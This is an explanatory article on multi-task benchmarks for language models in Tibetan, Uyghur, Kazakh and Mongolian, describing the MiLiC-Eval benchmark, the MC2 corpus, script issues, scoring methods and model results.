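# Multi-task benchmarks for language models in low-resource minority languages

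## Minority languages, their scripts and how a language model is tested

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large amount of text to continue whatever text a user gives it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Because most of the training text comes from the web, the models do best in languages with a great deal of text online, especially English, and much worse in languages with little. Researchers measure this gap by giving many models the same benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, under the same conditions. A multi-task benchmark combines several kinds of question, such as picking the meaning of a word, translating a sentence and solving an arithmetic problem, to show which abilities a model has in a given language.

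*MiLiC-Eval* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) is a multi-task benchmark for Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian as written in China, with about 24,000 test items across nine tasks. The four languages make a good case for study because they differ in how much text is available, in their scripts, and in whether a larger community across the border writes the same language in a different script.

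### Speakers and text

A minority language is one that a minority of a country's people speak. A low-resource language has little digital text, or little labelled data (texts to which people have attached correct answers), for training or testing a model. A language can be either without being the other. Russian is a minority language in several countries but has a vast amount of text online. Conversely, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online even when they have hundreds of millions of speakers, while English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses.

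Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Mongolian together have tens of millions of speakers, with about 16 million for Kazakh alone worldwide, but very little text is available for training. *MC2* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) examined how much text in these four languages the large public web collections contained. CulturaX, one of the biggest, had 718 megabytes of Tibetan and 403 megabytes labelled "Uyghur". It had no section for Kazakh in Arabic letters or for Mongolian in its traditional script.

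Even the Uyghur figure was too high. The group checked the 654 websites behind it by hand and found that 16% of the text was Kazakh or Arabic, which left 338 megabytes. In OSCAR, an older collection, the share was 33%. These errors occur because software that guesses a web page's language confuses languages with similar alphabets. If a model trained on this "Uyghur" text can also handle Kazakh, a researcher might conclude that skill carries over between related languages, when the model may simply have had Kazakh in its training data.

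The group then built MC2, a corpus that avoids automatic language detection by using a hand-checked list of websites for each language. They crawled each site from its home page and used a separate extraction script per site to keep the title and main text and drop menus and footers. By comparison, 42 of 100 Tibetan pages sampled from CulturaX still had headers or footers. The group also added cleaned text from existing collections and removed duplicates, which were common because minority-language sites often repost one another. Of 1.1 gigabytes of newly crawled Uyghur text, 520 megabytes remained after deduplication and filtering. Most of MC2 is news, so it has more formal prose than conversation.

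| Language | Script in China | CulturaX, that script | MC2, that script | CulturaX, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan | Tibetan | 718 MB | 2.2 GB | – |
| Uyghur | Arabic (Uyghur alphabet) | 338 MB | 736 MB | – |
| Kazakh | Arabic (Kazakh alphabet) | 0 | 937 MB | 18 GB |
| Mongolian | traditional Mongolian | 0 | 970 MB | 12 GB |

The zero for Kazakh covers only text labelled as Kazakh; Zhang and colleagues recovered 65 megabytes of Kazakh from the part of CulturaX labelled as Uyghur. Sizes in megabytes also overstate the amount of Tibetan and traditional Mongolian, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for each of their letters, compared with two for Arabic or Cyrillic and one for English.

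Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity in Unity, Theory in Practice*, checked two large corpora from 2025, DCAD-2000 and HPLT 3.0, and found that both still had far less data for Tibetan, Uyghur and traditional Mongolian than for Chinese. They also wanted to cover Zhuang, another minority language of China, but left it out because neither corpus includes it and good data were hard to get. Zhuang uses the Latin alphabet, so an unusual script can't fully explain why data are scarce.

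### One language in two scripts

Kazakh and Mongolian are each written in more than one script. Kazakhs in China, Iran and Afghanistan write in Arabic letters, while Kazakhstan uses Cyrillic. Mongolians in China write in the traditional vertical script, while Mongolia mainly uses Cyrillic. CulturaX has about nineteen times as much Kazakh text in Cyrillic as was collected for MC2 in Arabic script. "Low-resource" therefore better describes a language in a particular script than a language as a whole, and a model that does well on text from Kazakhstan may do badly on text from Xinjiang.

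The division is fairly recent. Kazakhs in the Soviet Union used Arabic letters until 1929, when the authorities introduced a Latin alphabet, which they replaced with Cyrillic in 1940. In China, Kazakhs used a Latin alphabet modelled on pinyin, the romanisation of Chinese, from 1964 to 1984, then returned to Arabic letters. Kazakhstan now plans to return to a Latin alphabet. According to Radio Azattyq's *Конкретных сроков перевода графики казахского языка на латиницу нет* (September 2026), the ministry of science and higher education is still working on the alphabet and has no date for the change. If it happens, Kazakh will have a third script, with very little text written in it.

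An obvious remedy is transliteration, rewriting a text in another script without changing the language. Fixed rules can do this for Kazakh because the Kazakh Arabic alphabet spells out every vowel. Mongolian is harder because the correct traditional spelling depends on context and no one-to-one conversion table exists. The available software makes mistakes that a native speaker has to correct.

### From a prompt to a score

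A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that a component called the tokenizer cuts from the input. The tokenizer has a fixed list of pieces, usually the strings that were frequent in some body of text. A common English word tends to be one token, but the tokenizer splits a word in a script that was rare in that text into single characters, or even into the bytes that encode them, so the same sentence takes many more tokens. XLM-RoBERTa, a widely used multilingual model from 2019, has more than 14,000 tokens in Arabic script, five in Mongolian script and three in Tibetan script. Long token sequences take more computation and also use up room in the prompt, the text that the tester gives the model.

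That room matters because models are usually tested with few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts a few solved examples in the prompt before the test question. The examples show the model what kind of answer to give without changing the model itself. MiLiC-Eval uses five examples for most tasks and three for writing headlines, where each example includes a whole news article. The instructions are in English.

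Scores shift with the choice of examples, so Zhang and colleagues prepared three alternative sets of them for each task. They ran models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) three times and averaged the results. They ran the larger models and the commercial ones only once, so a gap of a point or two between two large models in their tables deserves little weight.

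For tasks with one right answer, the score is accuracy, the percentage of items the model gets right. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score that random guessing would give. In a test of MC2, for example, three multilingual models sorted texts into ten categories. BLOOM, mT5 and ByT5 got 9.2%, 10.0% and 10.2% right, close to the roughly 10% that guessing would give. A Llama model with further training on MC2 reached 36.9%.

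The chance-corrected score puts this on a common scale:

chance-corrected score = (score − chance) / (100 − chance)

The result shows how much of the possible gain over guessing the model achieved. For the Llama model, it is (36.9 − 10) / (100 − 10), or about 30%. A model that guesses scores 0%, and a perfect one scores 100%.

The correction matters most when tasks have different chance levels. In MiLiC-Eval, the chance level is 25% for vocabulary questions, which have four options, and 16.2% for naming the topic of a sentence. In Mongolian, the 2024 model Qwen-2.5-7B scored slightly higher on vocabulary (31.0%) than on sentence topics (30.1%). After correction, its topic score is about twice its vocabulary score, at 17% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues report the chance levels but average the raw scores, so none of their averages include this correction.

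Low scores present two further problems. A model can score below chance, as TowerInstruct-7B did on Mongolian reading comprehension, where it got 0.5% and guessing would give 27%. The most likely explanation is that the model hardly ever produced an answer in the required form. Small tests are also noisy. The reading test has 200 questions per language, so the standard error from guessing alone is about three percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B's 31.5% on the same Mongolian test is hard to distinguish from chance.

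Translation has no single right answer, so it needs a different measure. chrF++ compares the model's translation with a human one, the reference, by counting the short runs of characters, single words and word pairs they share. It combines precision (how much of the output occurs in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference occurs in the output). Recall gets more weight, and scores run from 0 to 100. For example, if the reference has *tüyister*, Kazakh for "knots", and the output has *tüyis*, "knot", a comparison of whole words finds no match, but chrF++ still counts the shared letters. Partial matches like this are common in Kazakh and Uyghur, which build words by adding suffixes. Li and colleagues chose chrF++ for translation into the minority languages for roughly this reason, and kept BLEU, an older score that compares runs of whole words, for translation into Chinese.

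chrF++ scores for different target languages are not comparable, and a score of 25 does not mean that a quarter of the translation is right. Qwen-2.5-7B comes from a Chinese company and handles Chinese well, but on MiLiC-Eval's encyclopaedic sentences it scored 54.0 from Chinese into English and only 25.3 from English into Chinese. The lower score is probably due more to Chinese writing than to the model. One Chinese character often carries a whole unit of meaning, so two good translations with different wording share few characters. A difference in script can lower the score even more. A flawless Kazakh translation in Cyrillic shares almost no characters with a reference in Arabic letters, so it will score close to zero.

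MiLiC-Eval scores headlines with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in the output and the reference, with gaps allowed. If the reference is "heavy snow closes the mountain road" and the output is "snow closes mountain road", the sequence is four words long, which is all of the output and two thirds of the reference. The harmonic mean of those two proportions gives a score of 0.8. A good headline in entirely different words would score near zero. MiLiC-Eval gives no chance level for ROUGE-L or chrF++, so their scores can't be corrected for guessing.

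### Why several tasks, and the earlier attempts

A single test can give a very misleading picture of how well a model handles a language. In MiLiC-Eval, Llama-3.1-8B identified the right topic for 63.5% of Tibetan sentences, but it scored 9.3 in chrF++ when translating sentences from the same set of texts from English into Tibetan. A researcher would conclude that the model has a fair grasp of Tibetan from the first result alone, or almost none from the second. The two scores are on different scales, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but a multi-task benchmark reports both for the same model under the same conditions.

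Multi-task benchmarks covering many languages are several years older than MiLiC-Eval. XTREME, which Junjie Hu and colleagues published in 2020, combined existing tests in many languages into one benchmark. It measured cross-lingual generalisation by having researchers train a model on a task in English, where labelled examples were plentiful, and test it on the same task in other languages. MEGA (2023), by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, applied multi-task testing to generative models, which work from a prompt. XTREME-UP (2023) focused on under-represented languages and tasks useful to their speakers. BUFFET (2024) focused on how well models transfer a task between languages from a few examples.

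FLORES began as only a translation test. The same English sentences were translated into many languages, about 200 by 2022. Because the sentences match across languages, other groups could build new tasks on them. SIB-200 (2024) adds a topic label to each sentence. Belebele (2024) adds multiple-choice questions about short passages, in 122 language variants.

Zhang and colleagues found three gaps in this work. The first is in script coverage. FLORES, SIB-200 and Belebele include Kazakh and Mongolian only in Cyrillic, and Belebele also lacks Uyghur. The second is a lack of parallel items, meaning the same questions in every language. Benchmarks such as BUFFET combine separate datasets that cover different languages, so a low score in one language may come from harder questions, and the smallest languages are often left out. Third, they think MEGA and similar collections were built to include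 many tasks, with little attention to which skill each one tests or how the tasks relate.

The criticism about parallel items is fair for XTREME's successors but much less so for the FLORES family, where every language has the same sentences and the topic and translation tests share texts. P-MMEval (2024) had also combined parallel items with several tasks, though the group criticizes the choice of tasks in both P-MMEval and MEGA. The gap in scripts is the hardest to dispute, because nobody had benchmarked language models on Kazakh in Arabic letters or on Mongolian in the traditional script. The group closed part of that gap by converting the FLORES sentences and SIB-200 labels that already existed in Cyrillic.

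## How a parallel test of separate skills is built

MiLiC-Eval divides the ability to use a language into nine skills. Four are linguistic: lexicology (what words mean), syntax (how words combine into sentences), semantics (what sentences mean) and pragmatics (what a speaker means in a given situation, such as when "it's cold in here" is a request to shut the window). The other five are problem-solving skills: topic modelling (recognising what a text is about), contextual understanding, generation, translation and symbolic reasoning (here, solving arithmetic problems).

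There are also nine tasks, but they don't match the skills one to one. Vocabulary questions test lexicology, and two topic tests cover topic modelling. Choosing a conversational reply requires contextual understanding and pragmatics. Arithmetic word problems require semantics as well as symbolic reasoning, since the model has to understand the question first. Reading comprehension draws on several linguistic skills. No task tests syntax by itself, so Zhang and colleagues infer it from how well a model writes and translates. The score for a skill is the unweighted average of the scores on the tasks assigned to it.

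The benchmark grew out of a smaller one, *MLiC-Eval* by Zhang, Tao and Feng (2024), which had seven tasks and about 18,000 items. The new version added the vocabulary questions, which are its only test of single words, and a test of sentence topics. The topic test uses encyclopaedic sentences that were previously used only for translation, so the two tasks share them.

### Where the texts come from

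For headline writing, the group collected 1,000 articles per language, with their headlines, from news sites that publish in that language. They took only articles published after March 2024 because their own training corpus, MC2, includes news up to November 2023 and could otherwise have contained the test headlines. Newer training data, such as web pages from 2025 or 2026, may still include both the articles and their headlines.

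The passage-topic test also uses native text, with 600 news passages per language. Most come from CMLI-NLP's *MiTC*, a set of labelled texts in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur, Kazakh and Korean. The rest come from a similar collection called WCM and from a Uyghur news site. When the group checked MiTC and WCM by hand, they found errors from automatic collection and topic labels too close to tell apart, such as culture and literature. They removed texts in the wrong language, and texts that gave a name's English translation and so might give away the answer. Then they chose four clearly different labels for each language. Tibetan has education, travel, law and economy, while Uyghur has livelihood, travel, health and sport. Sport may well be easier to recognise than law, so a higher score in Uyghur doesn't show that a model reads Uyghur better than Tibetan.

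The vocabulary questions come from Wiktionary, a free online dictionary. Each asks for the meaning of one word, and the three wrong options are meanings of other words of the same part of speech. Otherwise, a model could recognise a verb by its ending and pick the only option that starts with "to". The words differ from language to language, and the group doesn't report how common they are, so the questions may be easier in some languages than in others.

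Native speakers translated the reading and mathematics questions from Chinese. The reading questions come from C3, a collection of exam questions for foreigners learning Chinese. The benchmark uses 250 of them, each with a dialogue, a question and several possible answers. The paper reports four answers per question, but a chance level of 27% implies that some questions have fewer. The 250 mathematics problems are at primary-school level and come from Wanjuan, a large Chinese dataset. Each answer is a number, so guesses are rarely correct.

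For the 50 mathematics problems outside the test set, the group also wrote worked solutions in English and Chinese. Earlier research had found that models solve problems best when they write out the steps in a language with plenty of text. A model can therefore read a problem in Tibetan and reason in English. The task measures comprehension of the problem but not the ability to explain the solution in Tibetan.

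The remaining texts are the FLORES sentences, for which Tibetan and Uyghur translations already existed in the right script. The group converted the Cyrillic Kazakh with fixed rules. They ran the Cyrillic Mongolian through an online converter, and native speakers from Inner Mongolia then corrected the output.

| Task | Items per language (test set) | Source | Text in the minority language | Answer and measure | Same items in every language |
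|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1,000 (900) | Wiktionary | native words | one of four meanings; accuracy | no |
| Sentence topic | 492 (432) | SIB-200 | translated; Kazakh and Mongolian then transliterated | a topic label; accuracy | yes |
| Passage topic | 600 (504) | MiTC, WCM, a news site | native | one of four labels; accuracy | no |
| Reading comprehension | 250 (200) | C3 | translated | one of the listed answers; accuracy | yes |
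| Response selection | 507 (407) | C3 | translated | one of four replies; accuracy | yes |
| Headline writing | 1,000 (900) | news sites | native | free text; ROUGE-L | no |
| Article translation | 1,012 (912) | FLORES | translated; Kazakh and Mongolian then transliterated | free text; chrF++ | yes |
| Dialogue translation | 773 (673) | C3 | translated | free text; chrF++ | yes |
| Mathematics | 250 (200) | Wanjuan | translated | a number; accuracy | yes |

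That makes 5,884 items per language, or 23,536 in all. Tasks with native text have different items in each language, which is hard to avoid because journalists writing independently in Tibetan and Kazakh don't produce the same article, so only tasks with translated text have the same items across languages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the translated items may contain translationese, wording that a native writer would not choose, and offer the native tasks as a partial remedy. They also acknowledge that no task tests knowledge of the four cultures, a gap that Li and colleagues later set out to fill.

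### One dialogue in three tests

In an invented dialogue like those in language exams, a woman asks a man whether the library is still open. He says it closed at five and suggests she come back in the morning. She answers that her book is due today.

In the reading test, the model gets the whole dialogue and a question, such as why the woman can't wait until tomorrow. It has to pick the right answer from a list.

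For response selection, the model sees up to three turns of the dialogue and chooses the next turn from four replies. The right one here is "But my book is due today." The three wrong ones, called distractors, are real sentences from other dialogues. The group found them with SBERT, a program that turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared the Chinese versions and took the three sentences closest to the right reply, which might include "But my visa runs out today." Because they chose in Chinese, the distractors are the same in every language.

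Similar distractors make the test harder because the model can't simply rule out replies on other topics. Some shortcuts probably remain, since only the right reply comes from the same conversation, and a model that connects "book" with "library" may find it without following the exchange. A similar distractor might also be a good reply, and the group doesn't describe a check for this. Such cases can't be very common, though, because the 2024 model Gemma-2-9B chose the intended reply in 92.2% of the Chinese items.

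For translation, the group split the dialogues into single sentences. These add everyday language to a test that would otherwise contain only encyclopaedic prose, but they lack their original context. The Kazakh *ol keldi* means either "he came" or "she came", and only the surrounding dialogue could show which is right. A model therefore loses points if it guesses the wrong pronoun.

The 250 reading questions yielded 507 response items and 773 sentences, or about two items and three sentences per question. Reusing the dialogues saved a lot of translation work, but one badly translated dialogue can lower a model's score on all three tests, so low scores on all three are not independent evidence.

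### Comparing languages and comparing tasks

When the same questions appear in several languages, a difference in scores can't come from one language having harder questions. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, solved 76.3% of the mathematics problems in Chinese and 38.0% in Uyghur. The model evidently can do most of the arithmetic, so its lower Uyghur score must come from the language, either because it reads Uyghur less well or because the translation made some problems less clear. With only the Uyghur score, a reader couldn't tell whether the model had trouble with the arithmetic or the language.

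The dialogues and mathematics problems were originally in Chinese and were translated into the minority languages, so the performance gap between Chinese and those languages includes the effect of any meaning lost in translation. The group produced the English versions with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and several authors checked the results.

GPT-4o-mini is also one of the models under test. chrF++ scores English translations of the Uyghur dialogues against references that GPT-4o-mini drafted, which could favour that model's wording. The Uyghur scores show no sign of this. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.6 on the encyclopaedic sentences, whose English text people wrote, and 44.5 on the dialogues. Google's Gemma-3-12B, which was not used to draft the references, dropped by about as much, from 44.9 to 41.1.

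Cross-task parallelism means using the same text for several tasks. If a model can name the topic of a set of sentences but can't translate them, harder sentences in the translation test can't be the reason, because both tests use the same ones. The two scores are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but a researcher can rank the same models on both tasks or follow both scores as models get larger. Zhang and colleagues followed both scores across seven sizes of Qwen-2.5 and found that topic scores rose much faster than translation scores.

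The group also argues that sharing texts reduces reliance on shortcuts, which seems too strong. A model that sees the word for "planet" and answers "science" gets the topic right whether or not the sentence appears in another test. The translation task does make the shortcut easier to detect, because the same model will fail to translate the sentence.

### Translators, checks and prompt examples

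The translators were university volunteers who spoke the minority languages natively and were proficient in Chinese. The group paid them about $1.50 per short dialogue and $0.50 per mathematics problem. Native speakers who corrected the converted Mongolian received $0.50 per sentence. If those rates applied to every item, the translations into four languages and the Mongolian corrections cost roughly $2,500, not counting the checks. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle to building such a test, and finding enough qualified people in each language is probably harder.

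A second annotator verified every translated item. The group doesn't report how often this person made changes, which would have given some idea of how many errors remain. They describe no second check for the Mongolian corrections and no human check for the Kazakh conversion.

Each task's items fall into three parts. The largest is the test set. A development set of 20 to 48 items lets researchers try out prompts and settings without looking at the test questions. The third part consists of three alternative sets of solved examples for prompts, each with 10 to 20 items that the group drew at random.

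### Syntax without a syntax test

Writing a headline or a translation requires more than syntax. A model may know the grammar but lack the vocabulary, or it may write a correct Kazakh sentence in Cyrillic and get almost no credit. In both cases, its syntax score falls even though its grammar may be sound.

The scoring adds to the problem, because a model that knows no Tibetan would get about 25% for vocabulary but close to zero for syntax. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues listed random-guessing scores of 25% for vocabulary and zero for headlines, translation and mathematics, with an average of 13.1 across all nine tasks. The later version leaves these entries blank.

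The difference persists even in Chinese, where Qwen-2.5-7B scored 92.5 on reading but only about 40 on translation, averaged over both directions. This low translation score does not show that the model's Chinese syntax is poor. A low syntax score in a minority language should therefore be compared with scores on the same tasks in Chinese, not with that language's lexicology score.

One alternative is to test grammar directly, as *MM-Eval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does for Mongolian in Cyrillic. Each syntax question combines a sentence from a language textbook with three wrong versions made by shuffling its words, and the model must pick the grammatical one. Each semantics question removes a word from a sentence and offers four words to fill the gap. All five models did better on syntax than on semantics. For instance, GPT-4 Turbo scored 90.7% on syntax and 72.5% on semantics, and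 Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1% and 28.1%.

This is only weak evidence against MiLiC-Eval's finding that models know some words but have a shallow grasp of syntax. The script is different, and recognising a correct sentence is easier than producing one. The shuffled sentences can also give away the answer, because the program split them at the spaces and left each full stop or question mark attached to its word. The correct *minii ner Baatar.* ("My name is Baatar.") competes with versions such as *ner Baatar. minii*, where the full stop is in the middle. In several of the paper's printed examples, only the right answer ends with a punctuation mark, so a model could choose it without knowing any Mongolian grammar.

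### Two hundred questions

The mathematics test is as small as the reading test, with 200 questions per language. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the standard error of its score is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets half of 200 questions right, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 7 points either way. With the 900 vocabulary questions, the margin would be about 3 points. Repeating the test with three sets of prompt examples doesn't narrow the 7-point margin, because the 200 questions stay the same.

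Parallel items make it easier to distinguish a real gap from chance. If two models answered separate sets of 200 questions and each got about half right, a gap of less than roughly 10 points could easily be chance. When both answer the same questions, only those that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If there are 60 such questions, the standard error of the gap is about √60 / 200, or 3.9 points, so a gap of 8 points is unlikely to be chance. The same reasoning applies to one model tested in two languages. The calculation requires the answers to individual questions, not just the percentages in the paper.

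The small tests also have a large influence on the overall average. Each task counts equally, so one reading question carries as much weight as four and a half vocabulary questions.

### Mongolia's wording in Inner Mongolia's script

The FLORES sentences were in the Cyrillic standard of Mongolia, where many modern words come from Russian. Speakers in Inner Mongolia have borrowed more from Chinese and differ in some everyday vocabulary. Unless the editors replaced words as they corrected the spelling, the Mongolian sentences in MiLiC-Eval use Mongolia's vocabulary in Inner Mongolia's script. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether the editors did. They describe the conversion as manual in a footnote and as software followed by correction in the appendix, but don't mention vocabulary in either place. The Kazakh sentences certainly keep the wording of Kazakhstan, because they were converted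 with rules that change only letters.

Identical wording in the Cyrillic and traditional versions helps in studying the effect of script, because only the script differs. It is a drawback when measuring how well a model serves people in Inner Mongolia, because a model that writes natural Inner Mongolian prose would lose points wherever the reference has a different word.

The scores give some evidence that something like this happens. Gemini-2.0-Flash, the strongest model in the paper, scored 12.1 when translating the encyclopaedic sentences from English into Mongolian and 20.1 on the dialogues, which native speakers had translated from scratch. In Uyghur and Kazakh it did clearly better on the encyclopaedic sentences, and in Tibetan the two scores were nearly equal. The model had no special trouble understanding the Mongolian encyclopaedic sentences, since it scored higher on them (52.7)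 than on the dialogues (48.1) when translating into English. So its Mongolian matched the converted references unusually badly. Different vocabulary would explain this, as would inconsistent spelling of foreign names or a tendency to switch to Cyrillic in encyclopaedic text. Readers from Inner Mongolia could settle the question by reading a sample of the 1,012 sentences and marking the words they would not use.

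## Scores by language and by skill when the questions are the same

Zhang and colleagues tested fifteen models on MiLiC-Eval in 2025, and only Gemini-2.0-Flash did well in all four languages. The others mostly did best in Uyghur and worst in Mongolian. The table gives the average over the nine tasks for seven of the models. Random guessing would average about 13. Even a very good model would score well below 100, because a good translation or headline rarely matches the reference closely.

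| Model | Year | Tibetan | Uyghur | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 2024 | 72.9 | 75.0 | 70.9 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 57.0 | 72.0 | 65.9 | 27.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2025 | 53.3 | 63.7 | 57.5 | 25.1 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 2025 | 41.2 | 60.0 | 50.4 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 36.6 | 63.6 | 48.9 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 41.3 | 52.5 | 36.4 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2024 | 29.4 | 48.0 | 37.0 | 24.9 |

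A model's score in one of these languages is a poor guide to its score in another. GPT-4o-mini matched Gemma-3-12B in Uyghur but was 17 points behind it in Tibetan. GPT-4.1 came second in three languages, but in Mongolian it did no better than several small open models and was almost 40 points behind Gemini. The paper doesn't explain Gemini's lead.

The amount of text online doesn't explain the order of the languages either. All fifteen models scored higher in Uyghur than in Tibetan, but CulturaX has about twice as many megabytes of Tibetan, and still somewhat more text after adjusting for the extra byte that each Tibetan letter takes. One plausible reason is that Uyghur is a Turkic language, so a model can use what it has learned from Turkish and Uzbek, while Tibetan has no close relative with much text online.

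These models are old by late-2026 standards, and there appear to be no published MiLiC-Eval scores for models released this year. Li and colleagues tested some newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on different questions and again found Mongolian the weakest of their three languages. The scores in the table are therefore better evidence about which languages and tasks are hard than about what the best current models can do.

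### How large the gaps are

Raw percentages make the gaps between languages look smaller than they are because they include points a model could get by guessing. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 57.0% of the reading questions correctly in Uyghur and 92.5% of the same questions correctly in Chinese, so its Uyghur score is 62% of its Chinese score. Guessing would give 27% in either language. The model scored 30.0 points above that level in Uyghur and 65.5 points above it in Chinese, which lowers the ratio to 46%.

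In one of their main comparisons, Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen-2.5-7B performs 64% as well in Uyghur as in English. This figure is an average over the four tasks that have English questions and answers of a comparable kind: sentence topics, reading, response selection and mathematics. The same correction for chance lowers it to 54%.

Correcting for guessing has the greatest effect when a score is close to chance. Gemma-3-12B got 86.4% of the vocabulary questions right in Uyghur and 31.2% in Mongolian, where guessing gives 25%. Its raw Mongolian score is more than a third of its Uyghur score. After correction, the scores are 82% in Uyghur and 8% in Mongolian, so the Mongolian score is only about a tenth of the Uyghur one. The word lists differ, and the Mongolian words may be harder, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

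Gemma-3-12B got 41% of the 200 Mongolian reading questions right, with a 95% margin of sampling error of about 7 points either way. Its true score is plausibly between 34% and 48%, which is entirely above the 27% expected from guessing. The correction for chance widens the margin because it divides by 73 rather than 100. The corrected score is 19%, with a range from about 10% to 29%.

With margins that wide, the test can't rank most of the models in Mongolian. Six of them, including GPT-4.1 and three Qwen models, scored between 41.0% and 46.5% on reading. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 84.5%, a lead too large for sampling error to explain.

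### From topics down to translation

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most models know a limited set of words and can recognise what a text is about, but have trouble following details. Models can also solve some mathematics problems when they reason in English. They do worst at generation and translation, and the group infers from this that their grasp of syntax is shallow. The scores of Gemma-3-12B, the best open model in the study, follow this order fairly well in three of the four languages. The first five rows below are corrected for chance.

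| Task | Tibetan | Uyghur | Kazakh | Mongolian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passage topic | 80% | 92% | 73% | 23% |
| Sentence topic | 65% | 70% | 72% | 9% |
| Vocabulary | 55% | 82% | 74% | 8% |
| Reading comprehension | 49% | 68% | 61% | 19% |
| Response selection | 44% | 76% | 66% | 22% |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 51.0 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 13.0 |
| Translation into English, chrF++ | 27.6 | 43.0 | 42.0 | 14.2 |
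| Headline writing, ROUGE-L | 36.6 | 27.1 | 24.2 | 10.2 |
| Translation from English, chrF++ | 21.9 | 21.9 | 13.0 | 8.4 |

Some differences in the table probably come from the questions. Gemma-3-12B scored much lower on passage topics in Kazakh than in Uyghur, but so did much stronger models. Gemini-2.0-Flash got 95% of the Uyghur passages right and 77% of the Kazakh ones, and GPT-4.1 got 96% and 80%. The Kazakh labels (politics, economy, culture and geography) overlap more than the Uyghur ones. The labels also seem to limit scores on sentence topics. Three small models scored between 86% and 89% in both Chinese and English, so Gemini's 82% to 85% in the four minority languages is already close to that limit.

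The Mongolian scores don't fit this order. Gemma-3-12B did better on dialogues than on single words, which is odd, since a model that knows hardly any Mongolian words shouldn't be able to follow a conversation. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-8B show the same pattern. GPT-4.1's corrected scores were 12% for vocabulary, 25% for reading and 25% for response selection, and Qwen-3-8B's were 6%, 27% and 25%.

My guess is that the models match strings of letters. The right answer to a reading question often repeats words from the dialogue, and a model can detect the repetition even if it can't interpret the words.

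Models may be answering the Mongolian dialogue questions by picking the option that shares the most letters with the dialogue. They can't do this on the vocabulary questions, which pair a single Mongolian word with four English meanings. Anyone with the models' individual answers could check whether they favour the options with the most shared letters. Until someone does, low but above-chance scores on the dialogues are weak evidence of comprehension.

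### Why translation looks like the weakest skill

The lower rows of the table use different scales from the upper ones. An average across both treats one point of accuracy as equal to one point of chrF++, though the two are not equivalent. A skill that includes translation tasks will therefore tend to have a lower score than one with only multiple-choice tasks, even if the model is equally good at both.

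Comparing each score with the same model's score in Chinese partly solves this problem. It works for translation into English, because the reference sentences are the same whether the model translates from Uyghur or from Chinese. On the encyclopaedic sentences, Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.3 when translating from Uyghur and 49.5 when translating from Chinese.

chrF++ also has something like a chance level, since any English sentence shares some letters and common words with any other. Several models that could barely read Mongolian still scored between 15 and 20 when translating it into English. Taking 15 as a rough floor, Llama's Uyghur score is (41.3 − 15) / (49.5 − 15), or 76%, of its Chinese score. The next table gives the same ratio for three models and five tasks, with the usual correction for chance in the multiple-choice tasks.

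| Uyghur score as a share of the Chinese score | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence topic | 77% | 87% | 83% |
| Mathematics | 50% | 69% | 73% |
| Translation into English | 41% | 76% | 53% |
| Reading comprehension | 46% | 51% | 47% |
| Response selection | 35% | 36% | 51% |

Topics still rank first, but translation into English no longer ranks last. For Llama, it is the second-best of the five, and response selection is by far the worst. The dialogues were originally in Chinese, which could have raised the Chinese scores on the last two tasks and so lowered the ratios. This effect is probably small, because the three models did about as well on the English versions, which are also translations.

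No similar comparison is possible for translation into Uyghur or for Uyghur headlines, because the reference texts are in a different language from the Chinese ones. Models may well write these languages badly. Gemma-3-12B's chrF++ scores for translation from English are low, between 8 and 22. But the evidence supports only the conclusion that models have more trouble writing the languages than translating them into English, not that they are weak at translation in general. Part of the trouble in Kazakh and Mongolian is that models often write in Cyrillic.

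### Whether one task can stand for the rest

Zhang and colleagues argue against using one task to stand in for the rest, although testing nine skills in every language is expensive. In their runs of Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, scores rose by a roughly constant number of points each time model size doubled. Scores doubled or tripled from the smallest model to the largest, but vocabulary and topic scores rose much more than headline-writing and translation scores, so measured progress depends on the task.

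They published those results as curves, but a later paper by three of the benchmark's authors and another colleague gives exact figures for some of the sizes. *Efficient Low-Resource Language Adaptation via Multi-Source Dynamic Logit Fusion* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides MiLiC-Eval into three groups: multiple-choice tasks; tasks with English output, namely translation into English and mathematics with English reasoning; and tasks that require writing in the minority language, namely headline writing and translation from English. It leaves out the vocabulary questions, so its averages are not comparable with the earlier ones.

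| Qwen-2.5 model | Multiple choice | English output | Minority-language output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 36.4 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 21.6 |
| 3B | 42.4 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 24.8 |
| 7B | 49.7 | 20.0 | 12.5 | 30.6 |
| 14B | 57.1 | 21.0 | 13.8 | 34.4 |
| 1.5B with further training on the language | 48.3 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 30.7 |

The English-output score doubled between 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters, while the minority-language score rose by about a third. Different scoring scales can't explain this gap, because each increase was measured on the same tasks at both sizes.

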